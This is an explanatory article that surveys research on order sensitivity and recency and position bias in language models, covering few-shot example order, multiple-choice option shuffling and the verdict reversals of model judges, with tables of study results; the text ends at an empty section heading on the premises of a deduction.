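# Order sensitivity and recency bias in language models, and the use of randomised prompts

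## How a language model reads a prompt, and when order should matter

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it writes its answer, which may include a question, a document or a set of instructions. Order sensitivity is a change in that answer, or in the model's accuracy over many answers, caused only by reordering items in the prompt whose order should not matter.

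Some models also have a position bias, meaning that items in certain places in the prompt have systematically more influence than items elsewhere. A bias towards material near the end is a recency bias, and a bias towards material near the start is a primacy bias. A model can be order-sensitive without having either if its answers change with the order but in no consistent direction.

By 2021, researchers were measuring these effects in OpenAI's GPT-3. Most work since then has tried to remove them. Other work introduces variation on purpose through randomised prompts, in which a program randomly chooses the order, the wording or some added text on each call. People do this to measure a model's uncertainty or to get more varied writing from it.

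### From prompt to answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how a model generates text from these tokens. The model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary as a possible continuation of the prompt. A function called the softmax then raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives positive numbers that add up to one, called the next-token distribution. A separate piece of software, the decoder, picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model computes a new distribution. Because each distribution depends on the tokens already chosen, one different token early on can lead to a quite different answer.

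Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.2 comes up about one time in five. Temperature adjusts the draw. The decoder divides every score by the temperature before it applies the softmax, so values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, and software usually treats that setting as a request for greedy decoding. Hydari and Iqbal work out the numbers for an imaginary customer-service system with four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

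| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask to clarify | Deny request | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.69 |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 1.39 |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 1.78 |

Entropy, in the last column, measures how widely the probability spreads over the possible answers. It is the sum of each probability times its base-2 logarithm, with the sign reversed. Entropy is 0 bits when one answer has all the probability, and 2 bits when four answers are equally likely. The model's scores are identical in all three rows, so high entropy is weak evidence that a model is unsure unless we also know the temperature.

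A user can show a model a task without retraining it by putting a few solved cases, called few-shot examples, in the prompt. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) gives a prompt with two of them. The first line contains the review "Subpar acting." and the label Negative, and the second contains "Beautiful film." and the label Positive. The third contains "Amazing." and stops where the label should go. The model's answer is whichever of "Positive" and "Negative" has the higher probability as the next token.

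Such a prompt has a format, a set of examples and a permutation, which is the order of the examples. Two examples have two permutations, four have 24 and eight have 40,320. The prompt's writer has to choose one, usually without thinking about it. Swapping the two solved reviews changes what the model computes, even though it doesn't affect whether "Amazing." is praise.

### What a swap changes inside the model

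The models in this literature are mostly transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector (a long list of numbers), which each layer revises. Attention lets one token's vector take in information from others. For every position, the model computes a query (roughly, the kind of information that would be useful there), a key (the kind of information the position offers) and a value (the information itself). The better a query matches a key, the more weight the model gives the corresponding value, and the output is the weighted average of the values. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy prompt, "refund order please", the last position gives a weight of 0.44 to "order", 0.31 to "refund" and 0.25 to itself.

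A causal mask usually restricts attention so that each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The model learns by predicting the next token, and without the mask it could draw on that token directly. A residual connection then adds the layer's output to the token's old vector, so the token keeps much of its original content from layer to layer.

When the two reviews are in their original order, the tokens of "Beautiful film." come after the negative review, so attention can mix information from that review into their vectors. The vectors for "Subpar acting." contain nothing from the second review, because the mask blocks attention to later tokens. Swapping the lines reverses this dependence. In both orders, the final position, where the model scores "Positive" against "Negative", can draw on both reviews, but the vectors for those reviews differ.

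A single attention layer with no information about position would not be sensitive to order, because a weighted average is the same whatever the order of its terms. Order starts to matter when masked layers are stacked. Most models also add an explicit signal of each token's position, as Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*. Language needs that signal because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words but mean different things.

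The answer may still stay the same when the order changes, because training can lead a model to nearly the same probabilities through different computations. The standard design does not guarantee this, so experiments are needed to show how close a given model comes.

### When order should matter

We need a standard for when a changed answer counts as an error. Alur and colleagues list several things whose order should not affect a model's answer: labelled examples, the options of a multiple-choice question, facts in a long document, the premises of a deduction, and candidate solutions to be checked by the model.

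The formal idea behind the list is exchangeability. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) defines a sequence of random quantities as exchangeable if every permutation of it has the same joint probability distribution. Tosses of one coin are exchangeable even when nobody knows the coin's bias. The statistician Bruno de Finetti showed that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if somebody had first drawn a hidden parameter, such as the coin's bias, and then produced each item independently from it. Few-shot examples fit this description well, because the task is the hidden parameter and each example is a separate piece of evidence about it.

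In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) call an ordering task-preserving if it leaves all the information relevant to the task unchanged. For coin tosses, that information is the number of tosses and the number of heads, so the correct forecast is the same after heads, heads, tails as after tails, heads, heads. A reordering that changes the right answer or the meaning of the task is not task-preserving, and they advise against averaging over such orders.

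The test applies to the prompt's exact wording, so a list that looks unordered may fail it. For example, the option "all of the above" cannot move to the top of the list, and a premise that begins with "he" must come after the text that says who "he" is.

In other material, the order is part of the meaning. Reversing the events of a story changes the story, and the later of two dated bank statements gives the current balance. In a recipe, only some of the order matters, since the cook must beat the eggs before folding them in but can chop the onions at any point. In *CAT-BENCH*, Lal, Cohen and colleagues (2024) asked language models whether one step of a recipe had to come before or after another. The best score was 0.59 out of 1 without examples, and rose only to 0.73 with explanations and examples. These scores are out of date, since they come from 2024 models. The models too often answered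 that one step depended on the other, perhaps because they took the order on the page for a necessary order. If so, the mistake resembles order sensitivity, since in both cases a model gives weight to an order that means nothing.

Later instructions should sometimes override earlier ones. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, says that an instruction is overridden if a later message from a source of equal authority contradicts it or makes it irrelevant. A user who asks for French and then for German should get German, and this is not recency bias. The document also says that a follow-up question can be hard to distinguish from a change of subject, and it tells the model to assume in doubtful cases that the earlier context still applies.

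Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, report some evidence that one model can respond to order where it matters and largely ignore it where it doesn't. They trained models on transcripts of psychological experiments to predict each participant's next choice, then shuffled the earlier trials 50 times for each prediction and measured how much the probabilities changed. The predictions hardly changed in an experiment where participants judged the similarity of objects in independently chosen sets of three. They did change in an experiment where order should matter, because each offer of money now or later depended on the participant's previous reply. This is only one experiment of each kind, and the models had been trained on data of just this sort. The second result also shows only that order had an effect, not that it had the right effect. Still,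 the results are a counterexample to the idea that a transformer must be order-sensitive everywhere or nowhere.

In both experiments the researchers knew how the sequence had been produced, but often nobody knows. Suppose a user gives a model twenty undated reviews of a restaurant and asks whether the restaurant is good. If the reviews are in random order, they are exchangeable for this purpose, and the answer should not depend on which comes last. If they run from oldest to newest and the kitchen came under new management last spring, the last few should count for more.

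Making the question precise removes part of the difficulty. "What share of these reviews is favourable?" has the same answer in any order, whether or not the reviews are dated. The answer to "Is the restaurant good now?" depends on when the reviews were written, but if each review carries its date, shuffling the list loses no information and should not change the answer.

The remaining case is the undated list with a question about the present. A careful human reader might reasonably give position a little weight here, but it is unclear in which direction. Many websites show the newest review first, so favouring the end of the list could mean favouring the oldest evidence. I would not know how to score a model on this prompt. The sensible fix is to print the dates or state that the order is random.

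### Three reasons for a different answer

Even with a sound prompt, an answer can change after a reordering for reasons other than the order. The most familiar is sampling. At any temperature above zero, the decoder draws tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce "Positive" on one call and "Negative" on the next. The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output is determined by a starting number called the seed. With the same seed, prompt, model and arithmetic, sampling gives the same text every time.

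However, the arithmetic can vary even when the prompt does not. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digit. Servers process many requests together in batches, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that in fast software the order of addition depends on the shape of the batch. If two tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can determine which one is chosen. Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab argued in September 2025 that this is the main reason commercial services give varying answers to a fixed prompt, since batch size changes with the load on the server. Willison (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found the case convincing. He had previously attributed the variation to processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order.

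*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a small test in which one fixed prompt was run through the model Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding, alone and in four kinds of batch. The output matched the solo run in three of the batches, but in a batch of eight identical prompts it diverged at token 58. The test shows that batching can change the output, but gives little indication of how often this happens.

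Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the size of the effect across twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size, again with greedy decoding. For one small reasoning model in a common 16-bit number format, accuracy on the 30 AIME 2024 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, or fewer than three answers. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. With 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviations fell to zero and 0.12 points. In one case where two runs diverged, the probabilities of "know" and "have" were 49.75% and 43.91% in the first run, and 46.64% and 46.65% in the second.

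Engineers can remove this noise, but doing so slows the model down. ICLR Blogposts' *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models* cites a test in which a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with software whose results don't depend on batch size, or 42 after some optimisation.

The remaining possibility is that the model received a different prompt. Reordering the examples, for instance, can change the model's output probabilities even with greedy decoding and exact arithmetic. Fixing the seed does not remove the effect, because the same random draw is now applied to a different distribution. Greedy decoding can hide the change. Suppose the only labels are "Positive" and "Negative", and swapping two examples lowers the probability of "Positive" from 0.9 to 0.6. Greedy decoding returns "Positive" for both orders, but sampling at temperature 1 now returns "Negative" 40% of the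 time instead of 10%.

Prompts also change without the user's knowledge. Hydari and Iqbal mention systems that add retrieved documents or stored memories before each call, so that two requests that look identical to the user reach the model as different text. According to the 2025 *Model Spec*, ChatGPT shortens conversations that grow too long, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts. When the assistant misses an early remark, a user may suspect recency bias even though the remark was no longer in the prompt. Experimenters therefore need to record the exact text the model received. They also need to send each version several times, because answers can vary even when the prompt is identical, and only variation beyond that can count as an effect of order.

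## Sensitivity to the order of few-shot examples

Few-shot examples are convenient for testing order sensitivity because their order rarely carries information about the task. An experimenter keeps the format and the set of examples fixed, runs the same test questions under several permutations, and compares the accuracies. Swapping in different examples measures selection sensitivity instead, and rewording the template around them measures format sensitivity. A researcher who draws new random examples for every run varies both the set and the order, and so cannot tell which changed the score.

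### Early results with GPT-2 and GPT-3

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of order alone. They drew ten sets of four examples from SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and ran all 24 permutations of each set through a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Reordering the examples could raise accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best systems of the time. With only two examples, accuracy was 88.5% when a negative sentence about Disney sequels came before a positive one about an independent film, and 51.3% when the order was reversed.

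In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested whether a bigger model or more examples would solve the problem. They ran all 24 permutations of four SST-2 examples through GPT-2 and GPT-3 models ranging from 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. With a good order, the largest GPT-2 model passed 90% accuracy, about as good as systems trained on more than 60,000 labelled sentences, while bad orders left models near 50%.

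On some tasks, accuracy varied less in larger models. On SST-2, its standard deviation was 10.7 percentage points for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and 0.6 points for the 175-billion-parameter one. But on Subj, where the model classifies sentences as subjective or objective, the largest model had a standard deviation of 7.3 points. These figures pool several sets of examples, so they reflect the choice of examples as well as their order. The largest model's figures come from only two sets with 12 orders each, because running it was expensive.

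Adding examples made the GPT-2 models more accurate but did not reliably reduce the spread in accuracy between orders, and sometimes increased it. This may not hold for much longer lists than would fit in GPT-2's context window of about a thousand tokens. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) tested newer models with up to thousands of examples and found them less sensitive to shuffling than with short lists.

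### Order against the choice of examples

Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, argue that earlier experiments attributed to order some variation that came from other factors. Testing the permutations of a single set of examples gives a result that depends on which set was chosen. They therefore compared ten orders with everything else fixed, repeated the comparison for 20 random choices of the other factors (the examples, the pool they came from and the division of the data), and averaged the 20 standard deviations.

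The averaging made a large difference to the measured effect of order. For Flan-T5, a small Google model, the standard deviation across orders on SST-2 was 3.0 points in one arbitrary configuration, measured on the F1 score, an accuracy-like measure that gives each class equal weight. Averaged over 20 configurations, it was 0.9 points, compared with 2.1 points for the choice of examples.

Their summary measure takes the standard deviation due to order, subtracts the standard deviation due to all the other factors together, and divides by the overall standard deviation. The score is positive only if order has a larger effect than all the other factors combined, so order can still matter when the score is negative. The average score for order was −0.28 on tasks with two classes and 0.16 on tasks with more. Minimal prompt formats also tended to make order more important.

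Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, attributed more importance to order. For each model and dataset, they drew ten sets of examples and ten permutations, and measured accuracy for all 100 combinations on 500 test questions. To apply the same permutation to different sets, they first put each set in a default order. They sorted the examples alphabetically, and in classification tasks they grouped them by label first.

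The results form a grid with a row for each set and a column for each permutation. If a(i, j) is the accuracy with set i in permutation j, and SD is the standard deviation, then:

- order sensitivity = the average over the ten sets of SD[a(i, 1), …, a(i, 10)]
- selection sensitivity = the average over the ten permutations of SD[a(1, j), …, a(10, j)]
- r = selection sensitivity ÷ order sensitivity

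A value of r above 1 means that changing the examples moves accuracy more than reordering them does. Across 15 models and seven datasets, order sensitivity averaged 0.0197 and selection sensitivity 0.0225, or 2.0 and 2.3 percentage points. Changing every example in the prompt therefore had an effect only about 14% larger than shuffling the ones already there. A selection of the models shows how much this varied:

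| Model in the study by Li and colleagues | Order (points) | Selection (points) | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.30 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 2.8 | 3.9 | 1.42 |
| DeepSeek Distill, 1.5 billion | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.01 |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.67 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.85 |

Larger models were usually steadier, although the 8-billion-parameter Llama was less steady than the smaller Llama models. The ratio r showed no consistent trend with size. GPT-5 nano had the lowest r, and Li and colleagues describe it as the most sensitive to ordering. That is true only relative to its selection sensitivity, since three of the open models had larger standard deviations across orders. The study included no other GPT-5 model, so we can infer little about the full-size GPT-5 from this result.

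The average r also varied with the type of task. It was 1.09 in classification and 1.46 in two sets of mathematics problems, where the model writes out its answer, so the choice of examples mattered more in the mathematics problems.

However, r understates the role of order. When the experimenters applied a fixed permutation to a new set, they also created a new arrangement. A permutation such as "put the alphabetically third example first" places an unrelated problem at the front of each set, so there is no reason for it to be good or bad in general. The selection figure therefore includes variation in how good the sets are on average and in how good an order each set happens to get.

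Order accounts for roughly 1/r² of the selection variance, because variances (squared standard deviations) add when their sources are independent. For the mathematics problems this is 1/1.46², or 47%, so nearly half of the apparent effect of choosing different examples would come from their order. The estimate is rough because r averages over many models. It does not apply to the classification tasks, where the default list is grouped by label. A given permutation there produces the same sequence of labels in every set, so it can be better or worse regardless of which examples are chosen.

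The two studies' findings conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues' classification tasks all had between four and fourteen classes. In the earlier study, Pecher and colleagues also found that order mattered more in such tasks, and least in tasks with two classes. I don't expect a single answer to whether order or selection is more important, because it depends on the task and the prompt.

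### Whether the effect has shrunk

The 39-point swing of 2021 is the gap between a good and a bad order in a striking case, so it can't be compared directly with a standard deviation of two points, which describes the typical distance from the average. If accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst of ten orders lie about three standard deviations apart, so an average model in the 2025 study would have had a gap of about six points. This is still much smaller than 39, but the tasks had also changed.

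Two datasets appear in both studies: AG News, where the model sorts news stories into four topics, and DBPedia, where it sorts encyclopaedia entries into fourteen categories. The table gives standard deviations in percentage points.

| Model | Study | AG News | DBPedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | Lu and colleagues | 7.3 | 2.5 |
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion | Lu and colleagues | 4.8 | 1.8 |
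| GPT-3, 175 billion | Lu and colleagues | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Li and colleagues | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Li and colleagues | 1.0 | 8.8 |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | Li and colleagues | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | Li and colleagues | 3.8 | 6.1 |

The comparison is loose, because the older figures combine the effects of example order and example selection, and the newer prompts contained more examples. The table does not show a steady decline in sensitivity. Some small models from 2024 and 2025 varied about as much as the largest GPT-3, while GPT-5 nano varied considerably more. On DBPedia, the Llama model averaged 32.6% over 128 random orders and reached 64.3% with the best one. Large swings still happen, but in this study they occurred only with particular pairs of model and dataset.

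Smaller swings can matter when the stakes are high. *Delta-KNN* (2025) tested how well Llama-3.1-8B recognised Alzheimer's disease from people's spoken descriptions of a picture, using all 24 orders of four examples. On a dataset of 130 people, accuracy with randomly chosen examples ranged from 66.9% to 75.4%, a difference of 11 people. Using the paper's own method to pick more helpful examples narrowed the range to between 75.3% and 79.2%. Reordering could have changed more diagnoses than these figures suggest, because new errors and corrected ones cancel out in the total.

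### Reasoning models and worked solutions

Tests so far give mixed evidence on whether reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are less sensitive to the order of examples. They could be less sensitive because they can work on the question itself instead of copying a pattern from the examples. In *Order Matters*, however, the two models with the largest average standard deviations across orders were the DeepSeek Distill models, small models trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

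In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied prompts in which each example includes a worked solution. They shuffled the same examples into five random orders and tested the reasoning models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on number theory problems. With 16 to 128 examples, the standard deviations of the scores across orders were between 0.3 and 1.4 points. Scores varied much more for Llama-3.1-8B, which is not a reasoning model, on geometry problems, with standard deviations between 3.6 and 8.1 points.

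The Llama result depended heavily on the source of the solutions. When the researchers replaced the dataset's solutions with ones the model had generated, the standard deviation fell to between 0.7 and 1.6 points. Average accuracy with 16 examples rose from 23.6% to 35.6%, even though all the generated solutions ended in wrong answers. Chung and colleagues suggest that a model can follow its own style of reasoning more easily. If they are right, some order sensitivity may occur because the model cannot use the examples well.

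They also tested GPT-5.2, a stronger model than any in the 2025 study, with two orders of the same examples. They represented each example's content as a vector, so that each order formed a path through the vectors. Both orders kept similar examples close together, but one path had gentle turns and the other had sharp ones. With 16 examples, GPT-5.2 solved 80.4% of the geometry problems with the gentle path and 72.7% with the sharp one. The gap shrank to 0.6 percentage points with 128 examples. On number theory problems, it stayed between about two and three points as the number of examples changed.

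This is good evidence that order can still affect a capable reasoning model. But we can't infer from it how much a random shuffle would matter, because the researchers built the two orders to be far apart.

Chung and colleagues also claim that for reasoning tasks, unlike simple classification, the spread between orders grows as the prompt gets longer. I am not convinced. When they repeated the test with a fresh set of examples, the standard deviation for Qwen3-14B was 0.9 points with 16 examples and 0.8 with 128. For Qwen3-8B it rose from 0.8 to 1.4, but five orders are too few to establish a trend of that size. With five draws from a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. The shrinking gap for GPT-5.2 on geometry is also evidence against the claim.

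*Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book by Luv Verma, reports a much larger effect, again with Qwen3-8B. Verma put five examples into five different orders and tested each order on the same 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The accuracies were 35.8%, 48.0%, 51.0%, 68.9% and 69.8%. The lowest came from the order in which the examples appeared in the source.

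This 34-point range is close to the 2021 results, yet it comes from a model that hardly reacted to order in the number theory test. Differences in the task and prompt could explain some of the contrast. Certain orders may also have led the model to format its answers in a way that the scoring software misread. Elsewhere in the book, Verma reports that a mismatch between prompt format and scoring method cut the measured accuracy of Qwen3-14B from about 77% to 21%. The order experiment does not separate wrong answers from misread ones, and Verma warns against treating five orders as an estimate of the average effect. Both explanations leave people who run such a benchmark with the same practical problem, because the reported score depends on an arbitrary choice of order.

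### Whether a good order carries over

Lu and colleagues found little sign that some orders are good across models, which would let a developer find one and reuse it. One permutation gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the next size down. They also ranked the 24 permutations by accuracy for each model and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between the 2.7-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 was 0.05. They found no shared pattern when they compared only the sequence of labels, such as two positives followed by two negatives.

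The correlation of 0.05 is weaker evidence than it looks. The largest model's accuracy hardly varied on this task, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The main experiments used 256 test items per dataset, so 0.6 points is fewer than two items. A ranking based on such small differences is mostly noise and would correlate only weakly with any other ranking. The drop from 88.7% to 51.6% is more persuasive because it is far too large to be noise.

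*Rapid Selection and Ordering of In-Context Demonstrations via Prompt Embedding Clustering* (Pham, Le and colleagues, 2025) put five examples in all 120 orders and compared the vectors from which a model computes its next-token scores. Within a single model, orders with the same first example tended to produce similar vectors. Orders with the same last example did too, to a lesser degree. This suggests that many of the 120 prompts are near-duplicates for the model. It does not show which groups of orders lead to correct answers, and one model may favour a label too much while another neglects it.

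Li and colleagues tested whether a good order transfers between datasets, rather than between models. They took the order that worked best on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and applied it to the harder competition problems in MATH. Average accuracy was 14.5%, compared with 14.8% for a random order and 18.8% for the best order on MATH. The best order for MATH also did no better than a random order on GSM8K.

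The failure to transfer between datasets is less informative than the failure between models, because the permutations rearrange an alphabetical list. The fifth problem alphabetically in one dataset has no particular relation to the fifth in another. A rule about content, such as "put the easiest problem first", might transfer better, but this experiment could not have detected that. The results do rule out reusing a list of positions. A developer who has searched for a good order needs to repeat the search after changing the examples, and should at least retest the order after changing the model.

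## Sensitivity to the order of options, premises and parts of the prompt

Few-shot examples share their arbitrary ordering with other parts of a prompt. These include the options in a multiple-choice question, two answers that a model is asked to compare, the premises of a logic puzzle, and a passage and the question about it. Experiments have found order effects in all four cases, but some reorderings change the task.

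### The options of a multiple-choice question

Changing the order of the options doesn't change a question, unless an option refers to those around it. In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) tested GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT on five sets of questions with three to five options each. They measured accuracy in the original order, then used the correct answers to look for the orders that gave the lowest and highest accuracy.

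| Question set | GPT-4, original order | GPT-4, worst to best | InstructGPT, original order | InstructGPT, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 84.3% | 71.7–94.6% | 72.3% | 48.3–91.4% |
| Logical deduction | 92.3% | 84.2–97.3% | 64.0% | 24.6–98.7% |
| Abstract algebra | 57.0% | 27.0–80.0% | 33.0% | 2.0–72.0% |
| School chemistry | 71.9% | 48.3–90.1% | 44.8% | 16.3–82.8% |
| Professional law | 66.1% | 53.4–78.2% | 48.6% | 23.7–74.3% |

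The often-quoted gap of "up to 75%" is the 74-point difference between InstructGPT's best and worst scores on logical deduction. An ordinary shuffle would not produce a gap this large, because the best score in effect counts a question as correct if any order of the options produces the right answer, while the worst score requires every order to produce it. A model that guessed afresh for each of the six orders of three options would have a gap of 91 points without favouring any position. The gap therefore shows how many answers change with the order, but little about whether the model favours a particular position. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjecture that uncertainty and position both matter, with position affecting the answer when the model is unsure between its top two or three choices.

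Ordinary shuffles have much smaller effects on accuracy. Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *The Order Effect*, shuffled the options of all 14,042 test questions in MMLU. GPT-4o's F1 score stayed at 0.83, while the smaller GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.76 to 0.73. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on the American law school entrance exam and found that shuffling did not significantly change the accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

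Individual answers can change even when accuracy stays the same, but these three models scored too high for many answers to change. GPT-5 got 98.8% of the larger set of questions right, and a model with that score in both orders can give different answers to at most 2.4% of them. The exam shows that option order hardly matters on questions that are easy for a model, but not whether the same model would be as steady on harder ones.

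Option order still affects answers on longer lists, at least for small models. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) reports that shuffling 20 options changed 17.8% of the answers from Qwen3-8B and 11.0% of those from Gemma 4 12B. In a second test, the experimenters moved only the options that the model had rated implausible when scoring each option separately. This still changed 15.3% and 6.0% of the answers, respectively. A preference for certain positions or letters cannot explain those changes, because the plausible options kept their positions and letters.

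*Maya a1* (2026) describes a similar result for a model that selects an option directly instead of writing an answer token by token. Across 24 random orders of 12 options, the model changed its answer on 10.7% of the items, but it showed no measurable position bias, as its accuracy did not detectably depend on where the correct option was.

*Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) reports that models lose a larger share of their accuracy under the worst order as the number of options grows. Part of this decline occurs because the experimenters tested as many orders as there were options, so a model had more chances to fail on a longer list. They also found that order sensitivity builds up over a series of decisions, which matters for software agents that choose from a menu of actions at every step.

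### Two answers compared by a model judge

Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of others, since human judges are slow and expensive. The judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. In a swap test, the experimenter repeats the comparison with the answers in the opposite order. The judge should pick the same answer both times. If it picks whichever answer is in first position both times, or whichever is in second position both times, it has reversed its verdict.

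Swapping the order of the two answers leaves the task unchanged as long as they are independent of each other, which they aren't in a debate where the second speaker replies to the first.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) ran 9,312 such judgments with four families of open models from 2024. The verdict reversed on 55.4% of pairs. The rate was 78.8% for Gemma 2, 53.4% for Yi 1.5, 47.3% for Llama 3.1 and 42.1% for Qwen 2.5.

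Suppose a judge picks the answer it considers better with probability p, independently in each run. Its verdict reverses when the answers are swapped with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.5. If the judge instead ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q, its verdict reverses with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is never less than 0.5. Gemma's reversal rate of 78.8% is too high for the first kind of judge and fits the second with q at about 0.88. The rates for Llama and Qwen are compatible with either noise or a mild position bias.

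Later models reverse their verdicts less often, but still frequently. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of pairs for Llama 3 8B, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test with answers that contain advertising, eight judges had an average error rate of 31.4% after a swap, and the best had 24.4%. These errors include changes from a tie to a preference or the reverse.

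Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges, including the leading models of April 2026, on 2,391 pairs of answers from the standard benchmark MT-Bench. Each judge saw the pairs in both orders, and position bias was measured as how far the share of comparisons won by the first answer was from 0.5. The bias was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.038 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B.

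These numbers imply more reversals than their size suggests. Leaving ties aside, a pair with a consistent verdict gives each position one win, so only reversed pairs can move the average away from 0.5. The share of reversed pairs must therefore be at least twice the bias, or at least 17% for GPT-5.4 and 38% for Qwen 3 8B. The bias doesn't set an upper limit on that share, because reversals in favour of the first answer cancel those in favour of the second. A low score like that of Claude Opus 4.6 thus rules out a strong lean towards one position on these pairs, but does not show that the verdicts were stable. *Judging the Judges* (2026) draws the same distinction and reports a bias of at most 0.04 in models that still reversed some of their verdicts.

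A judge's bias on one task is also a poor predictor of its bias on another. Norman and colleagues measured a bias of only 0.041 for Claude Haiku 4.5. But *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries from the SummEval collection, found 908 pairs on which order affected that model's verdict. The model chose the second summary in both runs on 794 of those pairs, and the first on only one. In the same experiment, GPT-4o mini chose the second summary both times on 273 pairs and the first on 27. Yet in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions.

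Small details of the prompt can have a similar effect. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey found that eight models together chose "Response B" about 61% of the time, and that changing the labels could shift this preference by five to ten percentage points. With one style of label, telling the models to avoid position bias increased their preference for the second answer by more than five points.

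A judge can give the same verdict in both orders and still be wrong. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on questions with a known correct answer. When the verdict stayed the same after the order was swapped, it was right on 60–69% of pairs, which means the judges gave the same wrong verdict twice on the other 31–40%. When the verdict reversed, the first verdict was right on 47–51% of pairs. That figure is almost bound to be near 50%, because one of the two verdicts in a reversal is right and the other is wrong, making accuracy over both runs exactly 50%.

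*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models as decision-makers in legal disputes. The experimenters reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, and found that Gemini 3 Pro favoured whichever party came first and Claude Haiku favoured whichever came second. Many individual outcomes changed in ways that a constant preference could not explain.

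### Paraphrases and relevant passages

Guan and colleagues also tested three comparison tasks without a list of factual options. In the first, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini decided whether two sentences meant the same thing. Swapping the sentences does not change the correct answer, and it had little effect on the models' performance. The F1 score fell from 0.74 to 0.72 for GPT-4o and stayed at 0.67 for GPT-4o mini.

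The other two tasks showed larger drops. When the models had to predict which of two long answers a person would prefer, swapping the answers lowered F1 from 0.53 to 0.50 for GPT-4o and from 0.56 to 0.51 for GPT-4o mini. When they had to find the most relevant of ten passages, shuffling the passages lowered F1 from 0.49 to 0.45 for GPT-4o and from 0.48 to 0.43 for GPT-4o mini. The paper gives most of these drops as percentages of the shuffled score, which makes them look about twice as large.

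Guan and colleagues were surprised that shuffling nearly always hurt performance. If the models were only sensitive to order, a random order should help about as often as it harms, so the original order must have had some advantage. They suggest that the models' training data contained similar sequences or the test items themselves. A simpler possibility is that the right answers appeared in some positions more often than others in the original data, which helped models biased towards those positions until the order was shuffled. In the passage task, shuffling also scattered blank entries through the list. In one sample prompt, the blanks moved from positions 9 and 10 to positions 2 and 7.

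### The premises of a deduction

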